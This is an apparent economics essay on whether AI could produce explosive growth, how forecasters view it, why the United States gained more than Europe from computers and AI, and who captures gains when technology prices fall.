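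The shakiest part of the work is the estimate of when companies automated each task, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1. The broader conclusion, that growth comes from giving machines new tasks as well as improving them at old ones, fits the weak-link argument but depends on the same data.

They then simulated the future from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving as fast as they have in business as a whole, which makes η in the condition above about 2.85, just short of 3. Growth would reach 19% a year in the very long run, but it rises so slowly that it is only 2.5% in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry,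 and η is about 6.2. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5%, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

In the slower simulation, the paths with and without these permanently human tasks look the same for 75 years, so economists could not tell from decades of growth data which path the economy was on. Existing data already provide some test of the faster simulation, in which growth is 4.2% from the start. American output per hour has grown only 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, but much of that period came before ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about what AI will do later.

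### Where the two sides disagree

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result from similar theory. They divide the economy into sectors whose research helps one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

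Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single gradual process automates both production and research, at a pace set to match history. Davidson and colleagues let software research become fully automated, far ahead of everything else.

Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that income per person grows each year by about 0.5% plus 1.43 times the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over that year. This assumes that σ is 0.3, people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, and capital's share of income is steady.

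| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until half are gone | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (average since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (Jones and Tonetti's faster case) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10.5% |
| 15% | 5 years | 22% |

Actual growth since 1950 has been somewhat lower than the 2.9% in the top row, because other influences subtracted about 0.6 points a year. Double-digit growth is possible even with severe bottlenecks, but machines would have to take over about 7% of the remaining human tasks every year, four times the historical pace. At a constant 7%, growth would be high but steady, and it would keep speeding up only if the pace of automation kept rising.

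Cheaper AI and more capable AI therefore have different effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises earlier models for treating them as the same thing. AI that writes the same code at a hundredth of the price strengthens a link that is already strong, whereas AI that can do a task only people could do before removes a weak link. The paper derives the condition for explosive progress from the speed at which AI is taking over research tasks, which people can observe today using data on how long a task AI can complete. Earlier work often asked instead what would happen after AI had automated all of AI research.

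### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI has had its most striking research successes in mathematics. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that the explosion in capabilities has already begun. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work on the problem, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, a person still contributed an essential step. But the work that followed matches what the optimists describe, in which a company with enough chips could do the work of thousands of mathematicians in four days.

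However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so few slow steps hold the work back. A proof also adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something. Progress in mathematics shows that AI can replace much research labour where thinking is the main constraint, but not how common such research is.

Research in other sciences has sped up less clearly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites Hao and co-authors' study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, but that the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, and three times as many papers need not contain three times as many ideas. If AI steers researchers towards the same well-documented questions,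 more of their work will overlap, which would lower λ in the idea equation.

The evidence from medicine is mixed too. Bazzichi and colleagues report that AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and mainly at companies whose experts can weed out false leads. But AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led to more basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known, so AI can also open up neglected areas. Even useful predictions must be tested in experiments and then clinical trials.

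The evidence on AI research matters most for explosive growth. AI laboratories increasingly use their own systems to do this research, as Davidson and colleagues note. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that the productivity gains are still too small to set off runaway progress, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The rapid pace of automation suggests that the gap will keep narrowing, which is a good reason to take the scenario seriously. But the process had not become self-sustaining in 2026, so a model that assumes full automation describes a situation that nobody has observed.

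Faster AI research would still depend on physical industries to raise growth much. A power station or data centre takes years to build, and the AI boom has already raised the price of memory chips. If AI progress needs more chips and electricity to test new ideas, construction will limit research as well as production. Jones argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output, which delays the largest gains. Robots that can build and repair things would ease the limit, but people and existing machines would have to build the first large generation of them.

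Moll and Imas add limits on the demand side. They argue that double-digit growth soon would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, including messy jobs.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, instead of on personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
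- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. The list of conditions is a little unfair to the optimists, because the conditions are related, and AI good enough to automate research would probably also help to automate other work. But spending patterns are a separate obstacle, and the falling income share of computers suggests it is a real one. Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win the bet if growth peaked at 12%, though that would contradict their article.

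### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of growth forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with an excellent record, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was American GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

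The survey also described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can do nearly all work in homes and factories. Economists gave this case a 14% chance and a more moderate one 47%. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 in the rapid case was 3.5% a year, with an 80% chance of growth between 1.0% and 7.0%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The economy would be about $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, or 25% larger.

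If the economists put about half of the remaining 20% above the range, they see only a 10% chance of growth above 7% even in the rapid case. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of the rapid case gives about a 1.4% chance of both. Their reasons for expecting so little are that earlier technologies took decades to bring economic benefits, people remain a bottleneck in many industries, the population is ageing, and energy, chips and construction limit how fast AI can expand.

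The 3.5% growth forecast for the rapid case nevertheless looks low. It is probably about 3% per person, which by the arithmetic above needs machines to take over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, about the same rate as since 1950. In the rapid case, machines could do most of those tasks by 2030. The economists must therefore believe that companies will take decades to use what the machines can do, or that people will keep paying for human work. Both are possible, but it would be odd for a technology this capable to spread no faster than tractors and spreadsheets did. Respondents also answered before the Navier–Stokes result and the other advances of 2026, so they might now think the rapid case more likely.

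People from both sides of the debate worked together on a model that gives a different answer. Korinek, a co-author of Davidson's paper, and Charles Jones wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) with three colleagues for an institute at Anthropic. The scenarios run to 2030, and Axios reports the results in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks for which the economy uses AI in 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
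|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher |

Growth reaches 15% a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario, according to the Indian news site Mathrubhumi. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic says that self-improving AI systems would probably drive this growth. The scenarios are illustrations without probabilities, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI. The extreme scenario is still informative because its 32% gain is possible even with bottlenecks. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 19% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, even if nobody changes jobs. The scenario is extreme because the gain arrives in about four years. Growth of 15% could therefore be a large one-time rise in output over a short period, after which growth would fall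 back.

Economists and AI developers disagree less about AI itself than one might expect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their different forecasts largely to economists treating bottlenecks as serious constraints. In a statistical test of a related question, Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better AI models alone will not settle that disagreement. The pace at which companies hand over whole tasks to AI, including awkward physical ones, would be much better evidence.

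## Why did some countries gain more from computers than others?

Output per hour worked rose by 85% in the United States between 1995 and 2025 (about 2.1% a year), but by only 29% in the euro area (about 0.9% a year), according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Europe had been catching up before 1995. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites estimates that American growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–95 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while European growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4%.

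The change coincided with the computer boom, yet European companies could buy the same computers at similar prices. Computers are not the whole explanation, because labour market reforms in some European countries also lowered average output per hour by bringing less skilled workers into jobs. Economists also dispute how well the statistics measure the gap, although van Ark (2026), in *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, thinks measurement differences are unlikely to explain most of the divergence in growth.

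### Which industries fell behind

A country can fall behind because it has too few fast-growing industries or because its industries improve more slowly than the same ones elsewhere. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer, 2008) broke growth down by industry and attributed the gap to the knowledge economy emerging more slowly in Europe. European companies invested less in IT, and fewer of them produced it. But productivity growth in making computers and chips sped up about as much in Europe as in the United States. The big difference was in services that use computers heavily, especially wholesale, retail and finance, where Europe had nothing like the American productivity boom.

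*The EU-US total factor productivity gap* (2008), written for the European Commission, also traces most of the American lead in total factor productivity to retail and wholesale, finance, business services and the manufacture of IT equipment. Europe did considerably better than the United States in network utilities. The finance figures need some caution, because the 2008 crisis suggested that part of the measured gain in American banking was not real. Retail is a more convincing case. Shops can use computers to adjust their orders almost continuously to what customers are buying, but only if they also change how they handle ordering, deliveries and staffing.

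The more recent gap also comes mostly from slower European growth within industries. Between 2018 and 2025, output per hour in the market economy, which leaves out government, education and health care, grew 2.4% a year in the United States and 0.3% in the euro area. Van Ark calculates that having the American mix of industries would have added only 0.4 percentage points a year to European growth. Matching American growth within each of 57 industries would have added 1.9 points, or about 80% of the gap.

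Digital industries matter more now than they did in the 1990s. They produce 12% of market output in the United States and 8% in the euro area but account for more than a third of the gap between the two. In programming and information services, output per hour grew 10.3% a year in the United States and 1.5% in the euro area. Trade, professional services and administrative services account for close to 40% of the gap, slightly more than their share of output. Even with 57 industries, the categories are fairly broad. A giant cloud company and a small web design firm can both count as information services, so some differences in what countries produce will look like differences in how efficiently they produce it.

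### A test of American management

Accounting by industry cannot explain why European shops gained less from their computers than American ones. The United States might be a better place to use computers, with tougher competition, lighter regulation, more graduates and a larger market. Or American companies might be run in a way that suits computers better.

Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tried to separate these explanations by studying American companies in Britain. A British shop owned by an American group draws on the same customers and workers as the shop next door and follows the same laws, so if it gets more out of its computers, its location can't be the reason.

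The study used official records from 1995 to 2003 on more than 11,000 British establishments outside finance, such as individual shops, offices and factories. About 8% belonged to American multinationals and 31% to other multinationals. The American-owned establishments had 27% more IT capital per worker than those of other multinationals, relative to the average for their industry. Other multinationals are the fairest comparison because companies that operate in several countries tend to be larger and more productive than purely domestic ones.

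Bloom and colleagues then estimated how much an establishment's output per worker rises when it adds IT, holding its other inputs constant. The table shows the results for a 10% increase in IT capital.

| Owner | Industries that use IT heavily | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Other multinational | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Purely British company | 0.1% | 0.2% |

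The American advantage appears only in industries that use IT heavily, including retail and wholesale, where most of the American productivity boom took place. The differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be chance. American owners got no more than others out of buildings, ordinary machines or materials. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from shifting profits to Britain or charging higher prices, since either would probably have made those inputs look more productive too.

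Bloom and colleagues tested whether American companies had bought British businesses that were already good with computers. Before the takeover, establishments that American companies later bought got no more from their IT than those that others bought. The advantage appeared two to three years after an American takeover but not in the first year, which suggests that the new owners needed time to reorganise. The evidence is fairly thin, with only 261 observations from before a takeover, and the difference between American and other foreign buyers is borderline statistically significant.

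To find out what the American owners did differently, researchers interviewed managers at thousands of companies about how each firm hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers. They matched the answers for 720 firms in seven European countries to data on computers and sales. The managers didn't know their answers were being scored, so they had less reason to exaggerate. American firms scored more than half a standard deviation above the average, and their European subsidiaries also scored well.

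Firms that scored high on personnel management got more from their computers, regardless of who owned the firm. Once the researchers allowed for this, the extra return to American ownership fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Other parts of management, such as setting targets and monitoring production, had no clear link with the return on IT. This is good evidence that personnel management explains much of the American advantage. But the researchers measured management only once per firm, so they could not observe whether firms that changed their practices then gained more from their computers.

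Bloom and colleagues estimate that the American advantage explains about half of the gap in productivity growth in the decade after 1995:

- The extra return for American-owned establishments was about 0.037% of output for each 1% of additional IT capital.
- IT capital per hour grew about 22% a year, so the advantage was worth 0.037 × 22 ≈ 0.8 points of growth a year in industries that use IT heavily.
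- Those industries employ about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy was about 0.4 points a year.
- American growth was at least 0.8 points a year higher than European growth.

"About half" is a rough guide. The estimate of the extra return is imprecise, with a usual margin of error from 0.009 to 0.065, which gives 0.1 to 0.7 points a year instead of 0.4. The calculation also assumes that companies inside the United States had the same advantage over European ones as American subsidiaries had over their rivals in Britain.

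Management practices also depend partly on the country where a company develops. Bloom and colleagues link American practices to strong competition, a large supply of graduates, flexible employment law and fewer family firms that pass to the eldest son. A European company could copy American promotion rules but might find them harder to apply under its own country's employment law.

### Poorer countries got the technology but used it less

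New technologies used to take much longer to reach poor countries than rich ones. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies, from spindles and steamships to mobile phones, spread over two centuries. They separated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, how much people use it after that. A country that gets telephones early but installs only a few has a short lag and a low intensity.

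Rich and developing countries now adopt new technologies at closer to the same time, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. Mobile phones and the internet reached both groups within a few years of each other, according to Comin (2016). In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) conclude that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain it in the twentieth. In an earlier version, they calculated that the two together account for 80% of the divergence since 1820.

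The 80% figure comes from a model, not an experiment. Low telephone use is both a cause and a result of low income, since richer people buy more telephones. The figure therefore depends on how well the model separates the two effects.

Companies in a poor country may have good reasons to own few computers. In *Do poor countries really need more IT?* (2015) and the research behind it, Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl found that, among 70 countries, the richer ones devote a larger share of their income to IT capital. They also found that two differences fully explain this pattern. Computers cost more relative to other goods in poor countries, and poor countries have more of the industries, such as farming, that need few computers anywhere. On this view, giving every farm a computer would raise output less than spending the same money on something else.

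A later version, *Do Poor Countries Really Need More IT?* (Eden and Gaggl, 2020), found that the link between IT use and income has weakened over time. It also argues that low IT use makes poor countries look further behind in technology than they are, because it partly reflects a shortage of the skills and other inputs that make computers useful. This is a good reason not to treat every gap in use as a failure. But a country might have few software companies and call centres because computers and internet connections were expensive, in which case cheaper IT could change its mix of industries.

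The arrival of fast internet in Africa provides a more direct test. Undersea cables reached different parts of the African coast at different times, mostly around 2010, and connected to national networks that already existed on land. In a 2019 paper, Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen compared people who lived close to those networks with people who lived further away, before and after a cable arrived. If employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly, any additional change near the networks is the effect of faster internet. Across three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, employment rose by roughly 3% to 13% in connected places. Less educated workers gained too, and there was little sign that jobs had simply moved from nearby areas.

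These effects are very large for a faster connection, and they have not held up well. David Roodman re-examined the data and found that most of the results depend on how one locates the survey respondents on a map. Hjort and Poulsen counted only places within a few hundred metres of a cable as connected, but most of their data are not that precise, and there is no clear technical reason for so narrow a zone. The idea that fast internet creates jobs in poor countries remains plausible, but this study is now weak evidence for it.

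### AI use in the United States and Europe

AI companies sell the same products at similar prices on both sides of the Atlantic. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden to see how many use such tools at work. They surveyed about 5,000 workers per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026.

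In 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The gap in time spent was wider. American workers used AI for 5.2% of their working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Sweden was ahead on one measure, with 9% of its firms using AI to produce goods or services in 2025, against 7% of American firms.

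Americans use AI more than Europeans partly because office workers, graduates and employees of large companies use it more everywhere, and the United States has more of them. Bick and colleagues calculated how many Europeans would use AI if each used it as often as a similar American. Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and company size explained 6.1 percentage points of the average 10.9-point gap, or 55%, and all of Sweden's gap. Britain's gap would have been larger if its workers and firms had resembled America's.

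Once the comparison also includes whether employers encourage their staff to use AI, it explains more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. This overlaps with the 55%, because the large companies and office jobs that are more common in the United States are also where employers encourage AI most.

Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. Encouragement probably did not cause all of that difference, because companies where AI is obviously useful are more likely to recommend it, and people who already use AI may be more likely to notice the recommendation. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that European employers could close most of the gap just by encouraging workers to use AI.

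Bick and colleagues also asked whether employers link pay to performance, promote on merit and deal with poor performers, much as Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen had done. Workers whose firms scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. This link vanished among workers who received the same encouragement, tools and training. Workers at companies with strong incentives therefore seem to use AI more because those companies are more likely to encourage its use and pay for it, not because the incentives push workers to find it themselves. The United States has more such companies.

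### Has AI already widened the productivity gap?

Bick and colleagues found that American industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to their pre-pandemic trend. In Europe, industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher had 2.2 to 5.2 points more growth between 2022 and 2024. The share of workers using AI is 11 points higher in the United States than in Europe, so the American estimate implies that AI has raised productivity by about 3.2 points more in the United States since 2022.

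The researchers say these estimates are not causal. They checked whether the European industries that now use the most AI were already growing faster in 2015–19. Those industries were not, so a long-standing advantage can't explain the result. The check does not rule out causes that began later, such as remote work after the pandemic. *Mind the Gap* (2026), their summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, also warns that AI use may be highest in industries whose productivity was already picking up for other reasons. Growing industries may have more money to spend on AI.

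The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. Workers in the same surveys estimated how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use it, AI saved 2.3% of working time in the United States and 1.4% in the six European countries. If companies turned all the saved time into output, American productivity would have gained about 0.9 points more than Europe's, less than a third of the 3.2 points. AI might also improve the quality of work, and people may use some AI without noticing it, but these seem unlikely to explain the rest, so most of the 3.2 points probably has other causes. A gain of up to about one point is more believable, though it rests on workers' own guesses.

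### AI use in low-income countries

AI chatbots reached most of the world within months of their release, a very short adoption lag, but use still differs widely between countries. In a 2026 study in *World Development*, Yan Liu and He Wang measured visits to AI websites in 2024. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people but generated less than 1% of the visits, while middle-income countries generated more than half. This measure misses people who use AI through messaging apps, which may matter more in poorer countries.

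European data show a similar pattern among countries that are all fairly rich by world standards. In 2025, more than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but fewer than 10% did in Romania, Bulgaria and Poland. Bick and colleagues find that the gaps are widening, with the standard deviation of adoption rates across European countries rising from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. However, average adoption in the European Union rose from 8% to 20% over the same period, so the gaps shrank a little relative to the average. Gaps in percentage points often widen while a technology is spreading quickly, and these could narrow later as the leading countries have fewer firms left to adopt AI.

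Equal access to AI may still bring unequal gains. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs an AI business adviser built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Revenue rose by 15% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well and fell by 10% among those whose businesses had been doing badly. Both groups received similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. The entrepreneurs' own judgement accounted for much of the difference, though newer models may give advice that is harder to misuse. If the same is true elsewhere, cheap AI could widen the gap between strong and weak businesses in poor countries without raising average revenue much.

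## Do the gains go to countries that make a technology or use it?

Some countries gained more from computers because their companies used them better. Others made computers, but this did not necessarily bring larger gains. In 2000 Singapore produced computers, chips and communications equipment worth 39% of its GDP, while Australia produced almost none, yet both seem to have benefited from the computer boom to a similar degree. The prices of Singapore's products were falling quickly, so most of the benefit went to its customers abroad.

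### How a fall in price moves the gain abroad

Suppose a country makes 100 chips a year, exports them all at $10 each, and spends the $1,000 on imported food and fuel. Better factories then let the same workers make 200 chips. If competition between chip makers halves the price to $5, the country still earns $1,000 and can buy no more than before, while its customers get twice as many chips for their money. Yet GDP measured at the old price of $10 doubles, from $1,000 to $2,000.

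Suppose a country doubles its chip exports from 100 to 200 and the price falls from $10 to $5. It still earns $1,000, because its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, have halved. If the price had fallen only to $7.50, the country would have earned $1,500 and kept half of the gain. It would also benefit from the lower price of any chips it used at home, as foreign customers do.

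British cotton is an older example. Its price relative to other goods fell more than sixfold between 1770 and 1841, and Britain exported about half of what it made. The economic historian C. K. Harley estimated that Britain gained about 12% of its 1841 income, and that the rest of the world gained about as much.

### Computer makers and computer buyers

Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, measured this transfer for 32 countries between 1996 and 2000. They compared actual growth with what it would have been if IT prices had moved in line with other prices. They did this for GDP using the IT goods each country made, and for domestic demand (everything a country's households, companies and government buy) using the IT goods each country bought. Domestic demand is the better guide to what residents gain, because people benefit from what they can buy.

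| | IT goods made, % of GDP in 2000 | Added to GDP growth, points a year | IT goods bought, % of GDP in 2000 | Added to growth of domestic demand, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39.2 | 6.71 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Malaysia | 31.5 | 3.31 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| Ireland | 14.2 | 2.10 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| South Korea | 9.7 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan | 8.9 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| United States | 1.8 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
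| Australia | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.25 |

The IT industry added more than twenty times as much to GDP growth in Singapore as in the United States, but cheaper IT added less to domestic demand in Singapore than in the United States. Cheaper IT also added more to domestic demand in Australia, which made almost no IT goods, than in Malaysia or Ireland.

The calculation counts cheaper IT as the only benefit, so it cannot show whether producers also earned higher wages or profits. Finland's IT production was worth 5.3% of GDP and grew about 20% a year, but by this calculation it slightly reduced GDP growth, because the communications equipment Finland made had not become cheaper relative to other goods. The method misses the gains an exporter can make when its prices hold up. Bayoumi and Haacker thought such gains were small, because competition was strong and the failures of some IT companies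 offset the large profits of others.

They also calculated the "social saving" from cheaper IT for 41 countries over longer periods. Social saving is a wider version of consumer surplus that adds up the gains to companies as well as consumers. If the price of a computer falls from $2,000 to $1,000, a buyer who would have paid the old price gains $1,000, and one who would have paid at most $1,200 gains $200.

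| Gain from cheaper IT, % of GDP | 1992–99 | 1985–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Singapore | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Australia | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Ireland | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Malaysia | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Thailand | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Singapore and Thailand both made a lot of IT, but Singapore does well here because it also bought a lot, while Thailand bought little. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because they depend on how strongly demand responds to price. Other plausible values for that response would make the American gain from hardware 17% smaller or 63% larger. The ranking of countries is more reliable because changing the value moves every country's estimate in a similar way. Bayoumi and Haacker also assumed that a company's savings from cheap computers stay in the country where it bought the computers. That is reasonable for the United States but less so for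 Ireland or Singapore, whose companies export much of what they produce.

### Krugman's model of America and Europe

In 2026 the same mechanism was central to a dispute about whether Europe is falling behind. American companies dominate software and digital services, and American output per hour, measured at constant prices, has grown about one percentage point a year faster than that of France or the Netherlands. In *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)*, the economist Paul Krugman described how such a gap could appear without either side becoming richer than the other.

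Krugman's model has two regions, America and Europe, with equal numbers of workers and no other inputs. There are two kinds of product, technology and everything else, and shipping is free. America makes all the technology, and people in both regions spend a fixed share τ of their income on it. Output per worker in technology grows at a rate ρ. In everything else, output per worker is the same in both regions and does not grow.

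- **Wages are equal.** Both regions make ordinary goods equally well and sell them at one world price, so their workers earn the same. American technology companies hire from the same pool of workers and pay the same wage.
- **America's measured GDP grows at 2τρ.** Technology accounts for a share τ of world spending. America earns half of the world's income and makes all the technology, so technology is 2τ of its GDP. Multiplying that share by the productivity growth rate gives 2τρ. Europe's GDP does not grow.
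- **Real wages grow at τρ in both regions.** Competition makes the price of technology fall at the rate ρ. Since technology takes a share τ of everyone's spending, the cost of living falls at τρ while wages stay the same.

If τ is 4% and ρ is 10%, technology makes up 8% of American GDP. America's measured growth is 0.8% a year (2 × 0.04 × 0.10) and Europe's is zero, but real wages rise 0.4% a year in both. After 25 years, America's measured GDP is 22% higher and Europe's is unchanged, although workers in both places can buy about 10% more. America's measured GDP grows twice as fast as its real wages because Europeans buy half of the technology.

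These numbers are fairly realistic. Krugman's *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which found that IT accounts for 8% of American value added and almost half of productivity growth. Output per hour in computer manufacturing has grown about 10% a year since 1988, though the rate is probably lower for the whole IT sector, which includes services.

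Krugman also points out that real GDP per worker has grown much faster in California, where much of the technology industry is, than in the rest of the United States, and that Texans don't worry about falling behind. But Texans can move to California for a better-paid job much more easily than Germans can, which weakens the comparison.

### Current prices or constant prices?

The dispute is about how to compare countries over time. One method converts each country's output into a common currency every year at purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same goods cost the same in both places. If a Big Mac costs $6 in America and €5 in Europe, the PPP for Big Macs is $1.20 per euro. On this basis, an hour of work in the euro area produced 86% as much value as an American hour in 2000 and 87% in 2024, according to Krugman. The other method values every year's output at the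 prices of one base year, and by this method Europe falls far behind.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, reply that a series of yearly PPP comparisons does not measure growth, because prices change each year along with quantities. If a country doubles its computer output while the price halves, the PPP series records no gain. They report that output per hour grew 0.85% a year in France over three decades, compared with 1.93% in the United States. At current PPPs the rates are 3.75% and 3.89%, both including American inflation, so the gap almost disappears.

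Krugman answers in *Europe Versus America* that he never disputed that European productivity grew more slowly, only what people infer from it about living standards. His example is the Netherlands, where output per hour in 2000 was 25% above the American level at constant 2020 prices. Krugman doubts that anyone believed this at the time. Aghion and colleagues find it plausible that the Netherlands was ahead and has since lost its lead.

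Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of base year. With 2020 as the base, the Netherlands starts 25% ahead and ends level, whereas with 2000 as the base it would start level and end about 20% behind. The difference in growth is the same either way, but we cannot tell from constant-price figures which country was richer in 2000.

The two measures suit different questions:

- **Constant prices** show how much faster one country's production is growing than another's. An economist who wants to know whether American companies are improving faster than European ones should use them.
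- **Current prices at PPP** show how much an hour's output in one country is worth compared with an hour's output in another in a given year. They are better for asking whether Europeans can afford less than Americans than they used to.

The economist Brad DeLong draws a similar distinction between wages measured in the goods workers make and wages measured in the goods they buy. DeLong (2026) agrees with Krugman that the gains from American technology are spread widely among its users.

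Krugman is right about which measure suits living standards, but falling technology prices probably explain only part of the gap. In his model, PPPs and national inflation figures should agree for any one type of product, since a phone costs the same everywhere. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2026 note by Robert Inklaar that compares the two measures within matching product categories and still finds a large difference, caused by the particular products that statisticians sample. Errors in one or both measures therefore explain part of the gap. Krugman's *European vs. U.S. Economic Performance* (2026) also lists measurement as an explanation, alongside the mix of industries.

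The United States also does not make all the world's technology. INET's *On the US-EU Debate* objects that Taiwanese chip factories and Chinese assembly plants do much of the work. In Bayoumi and Haacker's figures, the United States bought more IT hardware in 2000 than it made, so on balance it gained from falling hardware prices as a buyer. Krugman's argument therefore depends mostly on software and services. As van Ark's industry figures showed, digital industries account for more than a third of the recent gap in productivity growth, and Europe also lagged in ordinary services, where falling technology prices are not the cause.

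Household incomes are a useful check because they don't depend on either productivity series. Before adjusting for inflation, average household income grew 3.1% a year in the Netherlands and 3.3% in the United States between 2000 and 2021, according to Krugman's figures from the Luxembourg Income Study. Prices rose slightly more slowly in Europe, so Dutch incomes kept up with American ones. This supports Krugman's argument, but the comparison covers only one European country, and one of the richer ones.

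### When producers keep part of the gain

Krugman acknowledges in *Europe's Tech Lag* that his result depends on competition. Suppose each region has an income of $1,000 and spends $40 of it on technology, and higher productivity cuts the $80 total cost of making that technology by about $8. The table shows who receives the $8. In two of the cases, Europeans own 40% of the shares in American technology companies.

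| How much prices fall | America gains | Europe gains |
|---|---|---|
| By the full saving | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| By half the saving, all shares in America | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| By half the saving, 40% of shares in Europe | $4.40 | $3.60 |
| Not at all, all shares in America | $8.00 | $0 |
| Not at all, 40% of shares in Europe | $4.80 | $3.20 |

Garicano and a co-author argue in Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real* that producers keep a lot of the gains. They put Apple's profit margin at around 40% and Anthropic's margin on running its AI models at 70%. About 60% of American shares belong to American households and institutions, while the typical French or Spanish household owns almost none.

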